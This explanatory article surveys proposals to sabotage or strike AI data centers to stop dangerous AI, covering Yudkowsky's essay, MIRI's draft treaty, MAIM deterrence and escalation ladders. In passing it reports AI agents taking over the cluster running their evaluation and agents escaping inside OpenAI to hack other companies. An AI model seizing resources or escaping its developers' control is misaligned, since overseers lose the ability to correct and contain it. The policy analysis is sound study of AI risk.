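# Destroying data centers as a last-resort safeguard against dangerous AI

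## What destroying a data center is supposed to achieve

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that states should be prepared to destroy one, by sabotage or military strike, if nothing else will stop a dangerous AI project that depends on it. Most of them fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its makers might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky urged governments in a *TIME* magazine essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

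### Why advanced AI needs large data centers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Most of that hardware is graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Google and some other companies design their own equivalents.

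The chips do two jobs. The first is training, the long computation in which a model learns patterns from a large share of the text on the internet. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If every person on Earth did one calculation each second, the job would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time only because they use hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once. The second job is inference, which means running the finished model for its users. A single answer takes over 100 trillion calculations, so one training run uses as much computation as roughly a trillion answers.

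Whoever holds a finished model can run it on a small fraction of the machines that produced it, although a company with a mass audience still fills large data centers with inference alone (ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026). For the three developers that Ostrovsky charts, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. A developer that lost its main site would therefore lose research capacity even if no large training run was under way.

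Chips that work on one model have to exchange data quickly, so engineers pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove enough heat from the Nvidia rack, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release it into the air.

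The resulting sites use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego averages about 800. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The trend is clearer than any single figure. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

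Electricity supply also limits which countries can host large numbers of AI data centers. Epoch expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity, 2.5% of China's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Smaller countries can still power a few very large sites, but nearly all of them are unable to support a buildout on the American scale for now, so there are few states that anyone might want to stop.

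Sites of this size are hard to hide because satellites can see their chillers, but there may be no full list of them. The public database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more, but smaller facilities are harder for anyone to find. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are computing, so a forbidden training run may look the same as a hall full of customer-service chatbots. One site can serve many customers, and Epoch acknowledges that outsiders often do not know who is using the machines.

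### Buildings stay put, files do not

Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, says data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. He wrote this in October 2026, after Iranian drones had struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and Ukrainian drones had struck those of the Russian internet company Yandex. Those wars were not about dangerous AI, but the strikes showed that data centers are vulnerable in practice.

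A destroyed data center is slow to replace mainly because of the chips inside. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion in construction and equipment, by Epoch's estimate, and take a few thousand workers around two years. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in only 122 days, after being told the job would take two years. But xAI could buy its chips freely. Martin expects Russia to struggle to replace the American-designed chips in Yandex's supercomputers, and any state under export controls would have the same problem.

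Destroying a data center does not necessarily destroy the AI model trained there. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the AI behaves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. A modern system has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. The owner can keep copies in other cities or countries, and a thief can take one, which is the danger the RAND report addresses. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them after that, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight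 models.

An attack on a data center can deprive its owner of chips, power equipment and time, but it destroys a model only if every copy of the weights is on the premises. Before a training run ends, the finished weights do not yet exist, so there is less to save, although developers routinely store partly trained versions. Timing therefore matters a good deal, in ways that depend on the purpose of the attack.

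### Three different purposes

One purpose is to enforce a halt that states have already agreed on. If most of the world banned the training of more powerful models and one government, whether a signatory or an outsider, went ahead anyway, writers in this debate would call its facility a rogue data center. "Rogue" refers to the operators breaking the ban, not to an AI acting on its own. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China. They argue that a halt is only useful if it binds every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two powers that nobody enforced elsewhere might hold for a couple of years before another developer caught up. Their agreement would respond to a government that ignored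 the ban with sanctions and visa bans first, then, if needed, by disrupting the project.

Under a halt, the attackers would be enforcing a ban, and delaying the offender would be enough. A setback of a year or two gives inspectors and diplomats another chance and warns other governments that the ban is serious.

The second purpose is to stop a rival, and it doesn't require a treaty. A government may fear that another country is about to build an AI that will give that rival decisive military and economic power, and may want to stop the project first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates an argument of this kind by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect great powers to attack each other's AI data centers, with code or explosives, rather than let one of them reach superintelligence alone. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM,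 and hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary. Delaying the project is useful here too, but the attacker is now a competitor protecting its own security, and the target has broken no promise. The target will also have good reason to suspect that the attacker plans to continue the same work at home.

Whether the rival's success would be so decisive is disputed. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes examines the contest between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, task by task and at a bearable cost, and that this might sometimes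 fail. If he is right, and the same holds for superintelligence, attacking a rival's project is somewhat less urgent.

The remaining purpose is to disable an escaped AI, a system that runs or copies itself outside the control of the people responsible for it. The dangerous model already exists, so it is too late to interrupt its training. The targets are whichever machines it is running on, and those could be ordinary cloud servers in several countries, including the country that wants to destroy them. The operator may well be the first to want the system shut down. Delay is much less useful than it is for the other purposes, because one surviving copy with enough hardware can carry on. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's AI agency until 2026, devotes part of a lecture series, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026, introduced by Rob Wiblin),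 to why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Christiano points to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation.

People on both sides of the debate shift between these purposes. A strike that delayed a treaty-breaker by eighteen months would achieve the first purpose, but the same strike against an AI with copies on three continents might accomplish nothing beyond destroying a building.

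### Milder measures, and why a strike comes last

The simplest way to stop a data center is for its operator to switch it off. This works if the operator knows about the danger, agrees that it is real, and still controls the machines. If the operator refuses, a government can order the power cut. The order has to cover on-site power too, because large sites keep backup generators, typically diesel, and some have their own gas plants. Cutting the power harms no one directly, and the government can reverse it the next day. Both measures require authority over the site, so a government can use them at home, or abroad if the foreign government is willing to help.

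The options are worse against a foreign state that refuses to cooperate. Governments can demand inspections, impose sanctions or stop the sale of chips. The next step is covert sabotage, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run so that months of computing produce a useless model. This leaves the building standing and kills nobody, and the victim may be unsure who did it or even whether it was sabotage.

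Stokes puts the options in much this order. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as proposing physical infiltration or cyberattack first, because these might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are his final option, which he calls "the most dangerous" and the most likely to escalate. The headline makes him sound keener on bombing than he is, since his formal recommendation is that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Yudkowsky also lists an airstrike last, after a shutdown of the large computing clusters, a cap on training, international agreements and the tracking of every GPU sold.

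A strike comes last because it kills people who work at the site and can't be undone. It is also an open use of force on another state's territory, which that state's leaders would find hard to ignore. Everyone else who uses the facility is harmed too. When Ukraine hit Yandex, Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around town. Advocates accept these harms only because they believe the alternative could be far worse, up to human extinction. Leaving a strike until last assumes there will be time to try the gentler measures and see them fail, but a project close to its goal might leave little time.

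Strategists and lawyers also distinguish between two kinds of attack by a state that has not yet been attacked. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent, such as one by an army massing at the border, while a preventive strike responds to a danger that the striker expects later. Yudkowsky has spoken of destroying a data center "preemptively" while a country is still building it, but by these definitions that would ordinarily be a preventive strike, because an unfinished data center poses no imminent threat. A strike against an escaped AI that was already doing damage would not quite fit either definition.

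### The positions and what divides them

Yudkowsky and others who want a worldwide halt argue that it must be backed by force, and that a war over a violation would be terrible but less dangerous than the violation itself. Proponents of MAIM rely on deterrence. They expect governments that fear sabotage to hold back, so that few or no attacks take place. Critics consider both kinds of threat too unreliable or too dangerous to base a policy on.

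The disagreement is partly moral, but much of it is about facts: how badly an attack would damage a data center and how soon its owner could resume work, whether a state with spare chips and copied weights would lose its AI project or only a few months, whether destroying hardware could stop an AI that had already escaped, and whether the victim of a strike would retaliate. The rest is about law, because a state that strikes first has to show that it may use force against a future danger and that a building that handles other people's payments and email is a lawful target.

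## The case for force as the enforcement of a worldwide halt

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. On March 29, he published his alternative in *TIME*.

### What the essay demands

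Yudkowsky starts from the premise that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like present conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Developers adjust an AI's weights until it behaves as they want, rather than writing in its goals line by line. Nobody can read the weights well enough to know what goals the AI has, and nobody knows how to make it care about human life. A superhuman system that lacked such care would use the world's resources, including the atoms in human bodies, for other purposes. People who resisted would lose, much as a ten-year-old loses to a chess engine. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

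Six months would not help with the problem of making a superhuman AI safe. AI research took more than 60 years to get from its first proposals to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thinks that solving this problem could take at least half as long.

Yudkowsky therefore wants a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no end date and no exemption for governments or armed forces. He might exempt AIs trained only on biology, but would drop that exemption if it complicated matters. Under international agreements, governments would close the large GPU clusters, cap the computing power used in training and track every GPU sold. If intelligence agencies find that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, he wants governments to be willing to destroy it by airstrike and to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wants allied nuclear powers to say openly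 that they will accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The cap on computing power would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that fills a huge site today would need less than half a percent of that site's machines. An enforcer would then face many small targets instead of a few large ones. MIRI's governance team wants to restrict research into better algorithms partly for this reason, though it admits that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

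### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an appeal, but his case for force breaks down into seven steps:

1. A superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building it.
2. Learning to build one safely will take decades, and nobody will get a second try.
3. Until then nobody may build one, so the halt has to hold in every country.
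4. Some government may refuse to join, or may join and cheat, and nothing milder may stop it.
5. Destroying its data centers would end the project or delay it by a useful amount.
6. The expected harm of a strike, including the risk of nuclear retaliation, is smaller than the expected harm of letting the project go on.
7. Governments should therefore be willing to strike, and should say so beforehand.

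The case depends most on the claim that the AI would probably kill everyone. If that is close to certain, almost any war is preferable, because wars leave survivors. If the chance is one in a hundred, a government has to weigh it against the chance that its own strike starts a nuclear war, and could reasonably decide not to attack. Reviewers of Yudkowsky's later book focused on the same claim. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats whether the claim is true as the only question that matters, and a reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls it unproven.

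Scher and colleagues argue from a weaker premise. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They argue that 10% is enough to justify a halt. That seems right to the extent that a halt mainly means losing money and forgoing benefits. But a strike kills people immediately and may start a war, so the same 10% does not automatically justify it.

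A government deciding whether to bomb a facility also needs to estimate the chance that this particular facility will produce a fatal AI before anyone can stop it by other means. For many breaches of a ban, that chance would be low. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what a recent leading model took. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in use since early 2025, already exceeds that limit by a factor of about four. The first country to break the ban might be training something no more dangerous than DeepSeek-R1. The reason to strike would then be mostly political, because if the coalition let one breach pass, other governments might resume their own projects and the halt could collapse. That is plausible, but it needs evidence separate from any argument about what superintelligence would do to people.

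### How people read it

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept working on the technology. Futurism summarized his demand as a shutdown "by any means necessary". Other critics, many of them libertarians, accused him of calling for violence.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on March 30. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who break it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He added that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had stated these possible consequences openly so that opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth them. He considered threatening force "not very morally distinct" from using it, even if nobody ever has to carry out the threat.

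A day later he responded to readers who thought he had called for nuclear strikes. He said he meant that governments should destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear arms and threatened to use them. He was asking allies to accept the risk that the other side would start a nuclear exchange. He supported keeping the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

The essay never proposes a nuclear attack, so Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't call for first use of nuclear weapons. VICE's headline is harder to dismiss, because he had asked governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and anyone who accepts that ranking would choose nuclear war over extinction if those were the only two options. VICE also objected that if the United States or China bombed a data center on the other's territory, the two would go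 to war, and this objection applies even if the bombs are conventional. Under Yudkowsky's plan the two countries would enforce the halt as allies, so the target is more likely to be in a third country, but the plan offers no good solution if either ally withdraws.

Most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and he conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to strike a country outside its treaty. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He credited the strike with keeping Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, though historians disagree about that. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan and thought everyone would die, but he described the plan as what a coalition of nuclear powers could still do if enough people changed their minds.

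### Why a known threat should make strikes unnecessary

Yudkowsky wants governments to announce in advance what would make them use force, so that they never have to use it. In 2023 he blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about what would make countries fight, and he gave examples in an April 2026 post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. On one historical view, he writes, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite wording of Britain's warnings for weakness, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea, with perhaps 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built a data center that nobody could inspect, he would have diplomats tell its leaders that they are terrifying the United States and China, and that the data center will be destroyed unless they shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear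 weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them".

The threat of force has to work on governments that think the danger of superintelligence is imaginary, because a government that fears superintelligence has no reason to build it and hardly needs threatening. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say force must be available as a last resort because some leaders will wrongly see superintelligence as a benefit.

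In principle, such a government can be deterred without changing its mind about AI. It only has to believe that the coalition is frightened enough to attack. If an attack is certain, a new data center will lose its builder a great deal of money, whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Yudkowsky himself argues that even if large training runs were harmless, countries that believed otherwise should still warn everyone how they would act.

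A skeptic who thinks the danger is a fantasy has reasons to doubt the warning. The skeptic may conclude that the countries ahead in AI simply want to stay ahead, in which case the talk of extinction is a pretext and the threat may be a bluff. The coalition could counter that suspicion by giving up a great deal itself, closing its own clusters and letting foreign inspectors in. The *TIME* essay asks for something like this when it says China must see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. A threat from countries still training larger models would be unlikely to persuade anyone.

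Doubters also see more to gain, because if superintelligence is safe and everyone else has given it up, the one country that builds it might dominate the others. Its leaders could think that worth the risk of losing some data centers. The threat therefore has to be strongest against the governments that value the project most.

Clear warnings do not settle a conflict when both sides mean what they say. Yudkowsky imagines that Russia is certain to respond with nuclear weapons if its data center is destroyed, and that the allies are so afraid of AI that they will strike anyway. Each side knows what the other will do, but one still has to back down. He thinks it should be Russia, but Russia's leaders might expect the allies to back down instead. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence months before Germany invaded, and another common reading of that case is that Hitler understood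 the guarantee but did not believe Britain would act on it.

The threat would also have to stay believable for a long time. MIRI's team expects a halt might need to last decades. Governments would change many times over that period, and some of their leaders would probably doubt the danger from AI.

### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took the argument to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in the libertarian magazine Reason, they want governments to monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight, and make AI research a crime. If a rogue data center appeared anyway, an international coalition would destroy it through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes",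 even at the risk of nuclear war. They justify this by arguing that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

The position had changed little since 2023, but it now included cyberattacks and sabotage as well as airstrikes, which gave the coalition ways to act without bombing anyone. The limit of eight GPUs is far below the size of the giant sites that satellites can spot, and it would cover many university laboratories and small companies. Police and inspectors would do most of the enforcement.

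In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien reviewed how well the book had held up a year after publication. They pointed to the AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI that spring, reached the internet and begun hacking other companies by July. Those incidents are good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its own systems, which many skeptics had considered far-fetched. But the systems were not superhuman, and their behavior does not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

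### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's governance team published its draft agreement in November 2025. Abecassis, one of the draft's four authors, describes it as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat. The draft contains the most detailed published plan for using force to enforce a worldwide halt, though most of it covers what happens before force is used.

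Developers could train a model using between 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the prohibited level only with approval and under inspection. Owners of clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to a well-funded university laboratory's. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system by unanimous agreement, with help from a technical body.

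A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include cyber operations against AI development, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

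Countries outside the agreement have made no promises, so the plan starts by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to help with reasonable measures against them, or at least not obstruct those measures. Given credible evidence that an outsider was working toward superintelligence, members would turn to trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force would come after those, and under the draft it would apply to members and non-members alike.

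Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state that used force would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons and targets, and name the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say that similar treaties often leave such matters unstated. They spelled them out partly to make the threat clearer and partly to set limits on it. They base the right to attack on self-defense under the UN Charter, but that reading of the Charter is contestable when the danger lies in the future.

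The draft's limits are real, but it has weak points where it would matter most. Any member may take Protective Actions on its own judgment. The Council reviews them only afterward, and since it decides unanimously, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Either could also block an inspection on its own soil. The Council might therefore be unable to resolve a dispute between these two, the strongest members, and each would be left with its own right to use force. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, so a country that never signed could treat a strike as an act of war.

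Milder measures may also be too slow. The draft requires members to try them first except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", but sanctions typically take years to have an effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, because the agreement lets existing chips keep running, a country might break out of it quickly and leave others little time to react. If governments had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The team chose the more permissive version because it preserves the use of today's AI and is easier to win political support for, but under it the exception for emergencies could become the normal case.

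If a country withdraws from the agreement and later works toward superintelligence, the remaining members may still attack it. A member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its AI chips before it leaves. MIRI's team had in mind North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons program going despite the UN sanctions that followed. The notes to the draft mention other ways to stop a defector, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or putting AI sites in third countries, which could seize them. If these measures worked, they could stop a defector without the deaths an airstrike might cause. The team left them out of the text because it wanted to stick to minimal deterrence.

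### Force by states and violence by individuals

This argument concerns force used by governments. In his first reply to critics in 2023, Yudkowsky distinguished lawful from unlawful force and warned that calling a treaty "violence" might encourage actual terrorism. He wrote that he thinks many local zoning rules are wrong but does not endorse shooting the city councilor who enforces them.

The distinction became urgent on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested a 20-year-old man the same day. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the suspect had written online about human extinction through AI and had praised a "Warrior" who would kill for his ideas. He had also posted 34 messages on the public chat server of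 PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been one of its activists and that its moderators had once warned him. In July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing in the criminal case, according to ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Altman called the public's anxiety about AI justified and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026).

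Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that force by a well-run state is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn the rules, obey them and be left alone. A private attacker offers nobody that assurance. He also argued that individual violence could not achieve its aim. If one researcher or executive disappeared, another would take the job. If one company failed, its competitors would buy its chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. Violence would also lose the movement the public sympathy it needs to win a law.

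Some critics think the beliefs themselves are the problem. An essay discussed on Hacker News that month was titled *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*, and one commenter wrote that people who truly believed Yudkowsky would take direct action. Yudkowsky's point that companies and researchers are replaceable is a good answer, because attacking them would be useless however much someone feared AI. But that answer would be weaker if AI ever came to rely on a few irreplaceable people or factories. Zvi Mowshowitz's argument in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* doesn't depend on how the industry works. He also believes that AI is likely to kill everyone, but he holds that political violence would be immoral even if it worked.

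A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that in the English Civil War, Parliament had a better claim to lawful force than the king did, because the king was breaking the norms that Parliament upheld. States can use force lawlessly, so whether an act is lawful cannot depend only on who commits it. The objection also applies to airstrikes. No world government has a monopoly on force, and a country outside the treaty never agreed to the rule it would be punished for breaking. If a coalition announced its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, its strikes would still meet Yudkowsky's test of being predictable and avoidable, but that would not make them legal.

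MIRI kept the provision for military action in the summary of the draft that it published in May 2026, a month after the attack on Altman's home. It described that action as a last resort for states, subject to review by the Council. Yudkowsky complains that opponents misquote him as wanting to bomb data centers in general, when he had written about protecting a ban that was already working. His reasoning supports the narrower position. If wrecking one company's site accomplishes nothing while its competitors carry on, neither does destroying one country's data centers while other countries keep training, so his argument gives governments no reason to bomb anyone until most of the world has stopped.

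## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty depends on the United States and China agreeing to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects no such agreement at the outset. It predicts that great powers will keep competing in AI but will threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, and it recommends ways to keep those threats from leading to war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

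Their arrangement, MAIM, and Yudkowsky's plan both rest on the assumption that, at some point before an AI becomes smarter than people, outsiders will be able to see the danger and still have time to stop it. MIRI spells out this assumption in *Refining MAIM*. Yudkowsky's plan relies on a coalition to enforce a common rule, while MAIM relies on each power to act for its own security, without having to sign an agreement.

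### A threat whether or not the rival keeps control

A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it could put superhuman AI scientists to work on weapons. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview with Kevin Frazier for Lawfare's podcast, Hendrycks gives examples that would weaken other countries' nuclear forces: sensors that find submarines, ways of tracking mobile missile launchers, and a missile defense that works. A country whose nuclear weapons no longer protected it would have to do what the rival demanded. If the rival instead lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger, including the rival.

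A government can therefore fear the project without deciding which outcome is more likely. Leaders who think an AI takeover is science fiction may still believe that superintelligence would make another country all-powerful. A reader of Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) called this a big selling point. It is an advantage over the case for a worldwide halt, whose supporters would have to coerce any government that doesn't share their fear of AI.

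Rivals in AI are often only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that even so small a lead could bring someone to power over the world, because it could grow quickly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the research needed to build better AIs. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of OpenAI, which he thought had about 200 researchers. With an AI as good as they were, the company could run 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed, which together would do as much thinking as 10 million researchers. Progress wouldn't speed up nearly that much, because researchers also run experiments, which need chips that the copies would have to share. But a far smaller speedup could still turn a lead of months into one of years.

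Hendrycks and Khoja also think a developer is most likely to lose control during a recursion, since AIs would be designing their successors with little human oversight. Even the developer's allies would then have reason to object.

### Why racing would not pay

Supporters also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that guarding against such disruption would take time and effort that a country needs to stay competitive. Spies are also hard to keep out. Hendrycks says that foreign governments could follow most of what happens at American AI companies through their workplace chat software, and that firing every researcher with ties to China would cripple the companies.

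If each power can wreck the others' projects, a government that races for superintelligence should expect to lose its investment before it wins anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that the threat alone might be enough to deter governments from racing.

The more a government values superintelligence, the more reliable the sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose the government values superintelligence at *V*, would lose *L* if its rivals ruined the project, and gains nothing by holding back. If *p* is the chance that the rivals succeed, racing is better on average than holding back when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*. If *V* is ten times *L*, a government that cared only about averages would race unless *p* were above 10/11, or about 90.9%. One rival with a 70% chance of success would not deter it, but two rivals with independent 70% chances barely would,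 because at least one would succeed 91% of the time.

MAIM therefore works best when several countries are able and willing to intervene. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect Russia to be one of them. In their *TIME* essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first and so has every reason to stop others. Deterrence is also stronger if the racing government fears losing control of its own AI, since winning is then worth less to it, or if it stands to lose more than just the project. But a government that holds back must also trust that it can stop everyone else, because otherwise holding back lets someone else win.

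### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym deliberately echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other. MAD depends on each power's ability to retaliate even after suffering a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability.

Under MAIM, a government acts before its rival has succeeded, to stop the project rather than to punish anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They call it preemption, although most MAIM attacks would come early enough to count as preventive.

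Timing is much harder as a result. A nuclear power can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, provided enough of its weapons survive. But a government relying on MAIM can't wait for proof, because a rival with superintelligence might be able to block the sabotage or hit back with new weapons. If the government acts too early, it attacks an ordinary commercial project and starts a needless conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it might take only days or weeks.

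A government also has to detect when a recursion begins, which is much less obvious than a missile launch. Satellites can find a large data center, and Hendrycks points out that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared into the desert, but neither would reveal when the recursion starts. The same chips may draw the same power the day before AIs take over the research and the day after, and the difference is in who chooses the experiments. To learn that, a government needs sources inside the project or access granted by its owner.

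MAIM requires less than MAD in other respects. A country that wants to retaliate must know who attacked it, whereas sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. A nuclear exchange would mean that deterrence had failed, but sabotage can still stop a project after the threat has failed to deter it. MAD has also had to last for generations, while Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks told Frazier that in the longer run countries might accept a recursion if several of them ran it together and clearly shared the benefits.

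Critics, including the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think these differences undermine the comparison. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they use MAD mainly to explain the idea and that their case rests on the features of AI.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping a project on an escalation ladder, from spying to open attack. The ladder has thresholds where covert sabotage, overt sabotage and physical force begin.

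The first step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, how far along it is and which sites matter. Every later step depends on this information. Espionage is also the step least likely to cause a crisis, because governments already spy on each other constantly.

A government moves from watching a project to damaging it when it turns to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium. Training a large model often goes wrong without any sabotage, so the developer may blame its own engineers.

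Sabotage that looks like a bug can delay a project, but it is a poor deterrent because the developer will fix the supposed bug and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence can work without the victim knowing who is responsible, but the victim must at least suspect that somebody caused the failure on purpose.

An overt cyberattack might shut down a site's cooling or the power plant that supplies it, and the owner would see at once that the outage was an attack. The attacker would send a message as well as cause damage, and the victim's leaders would have to decide in public how to respond.

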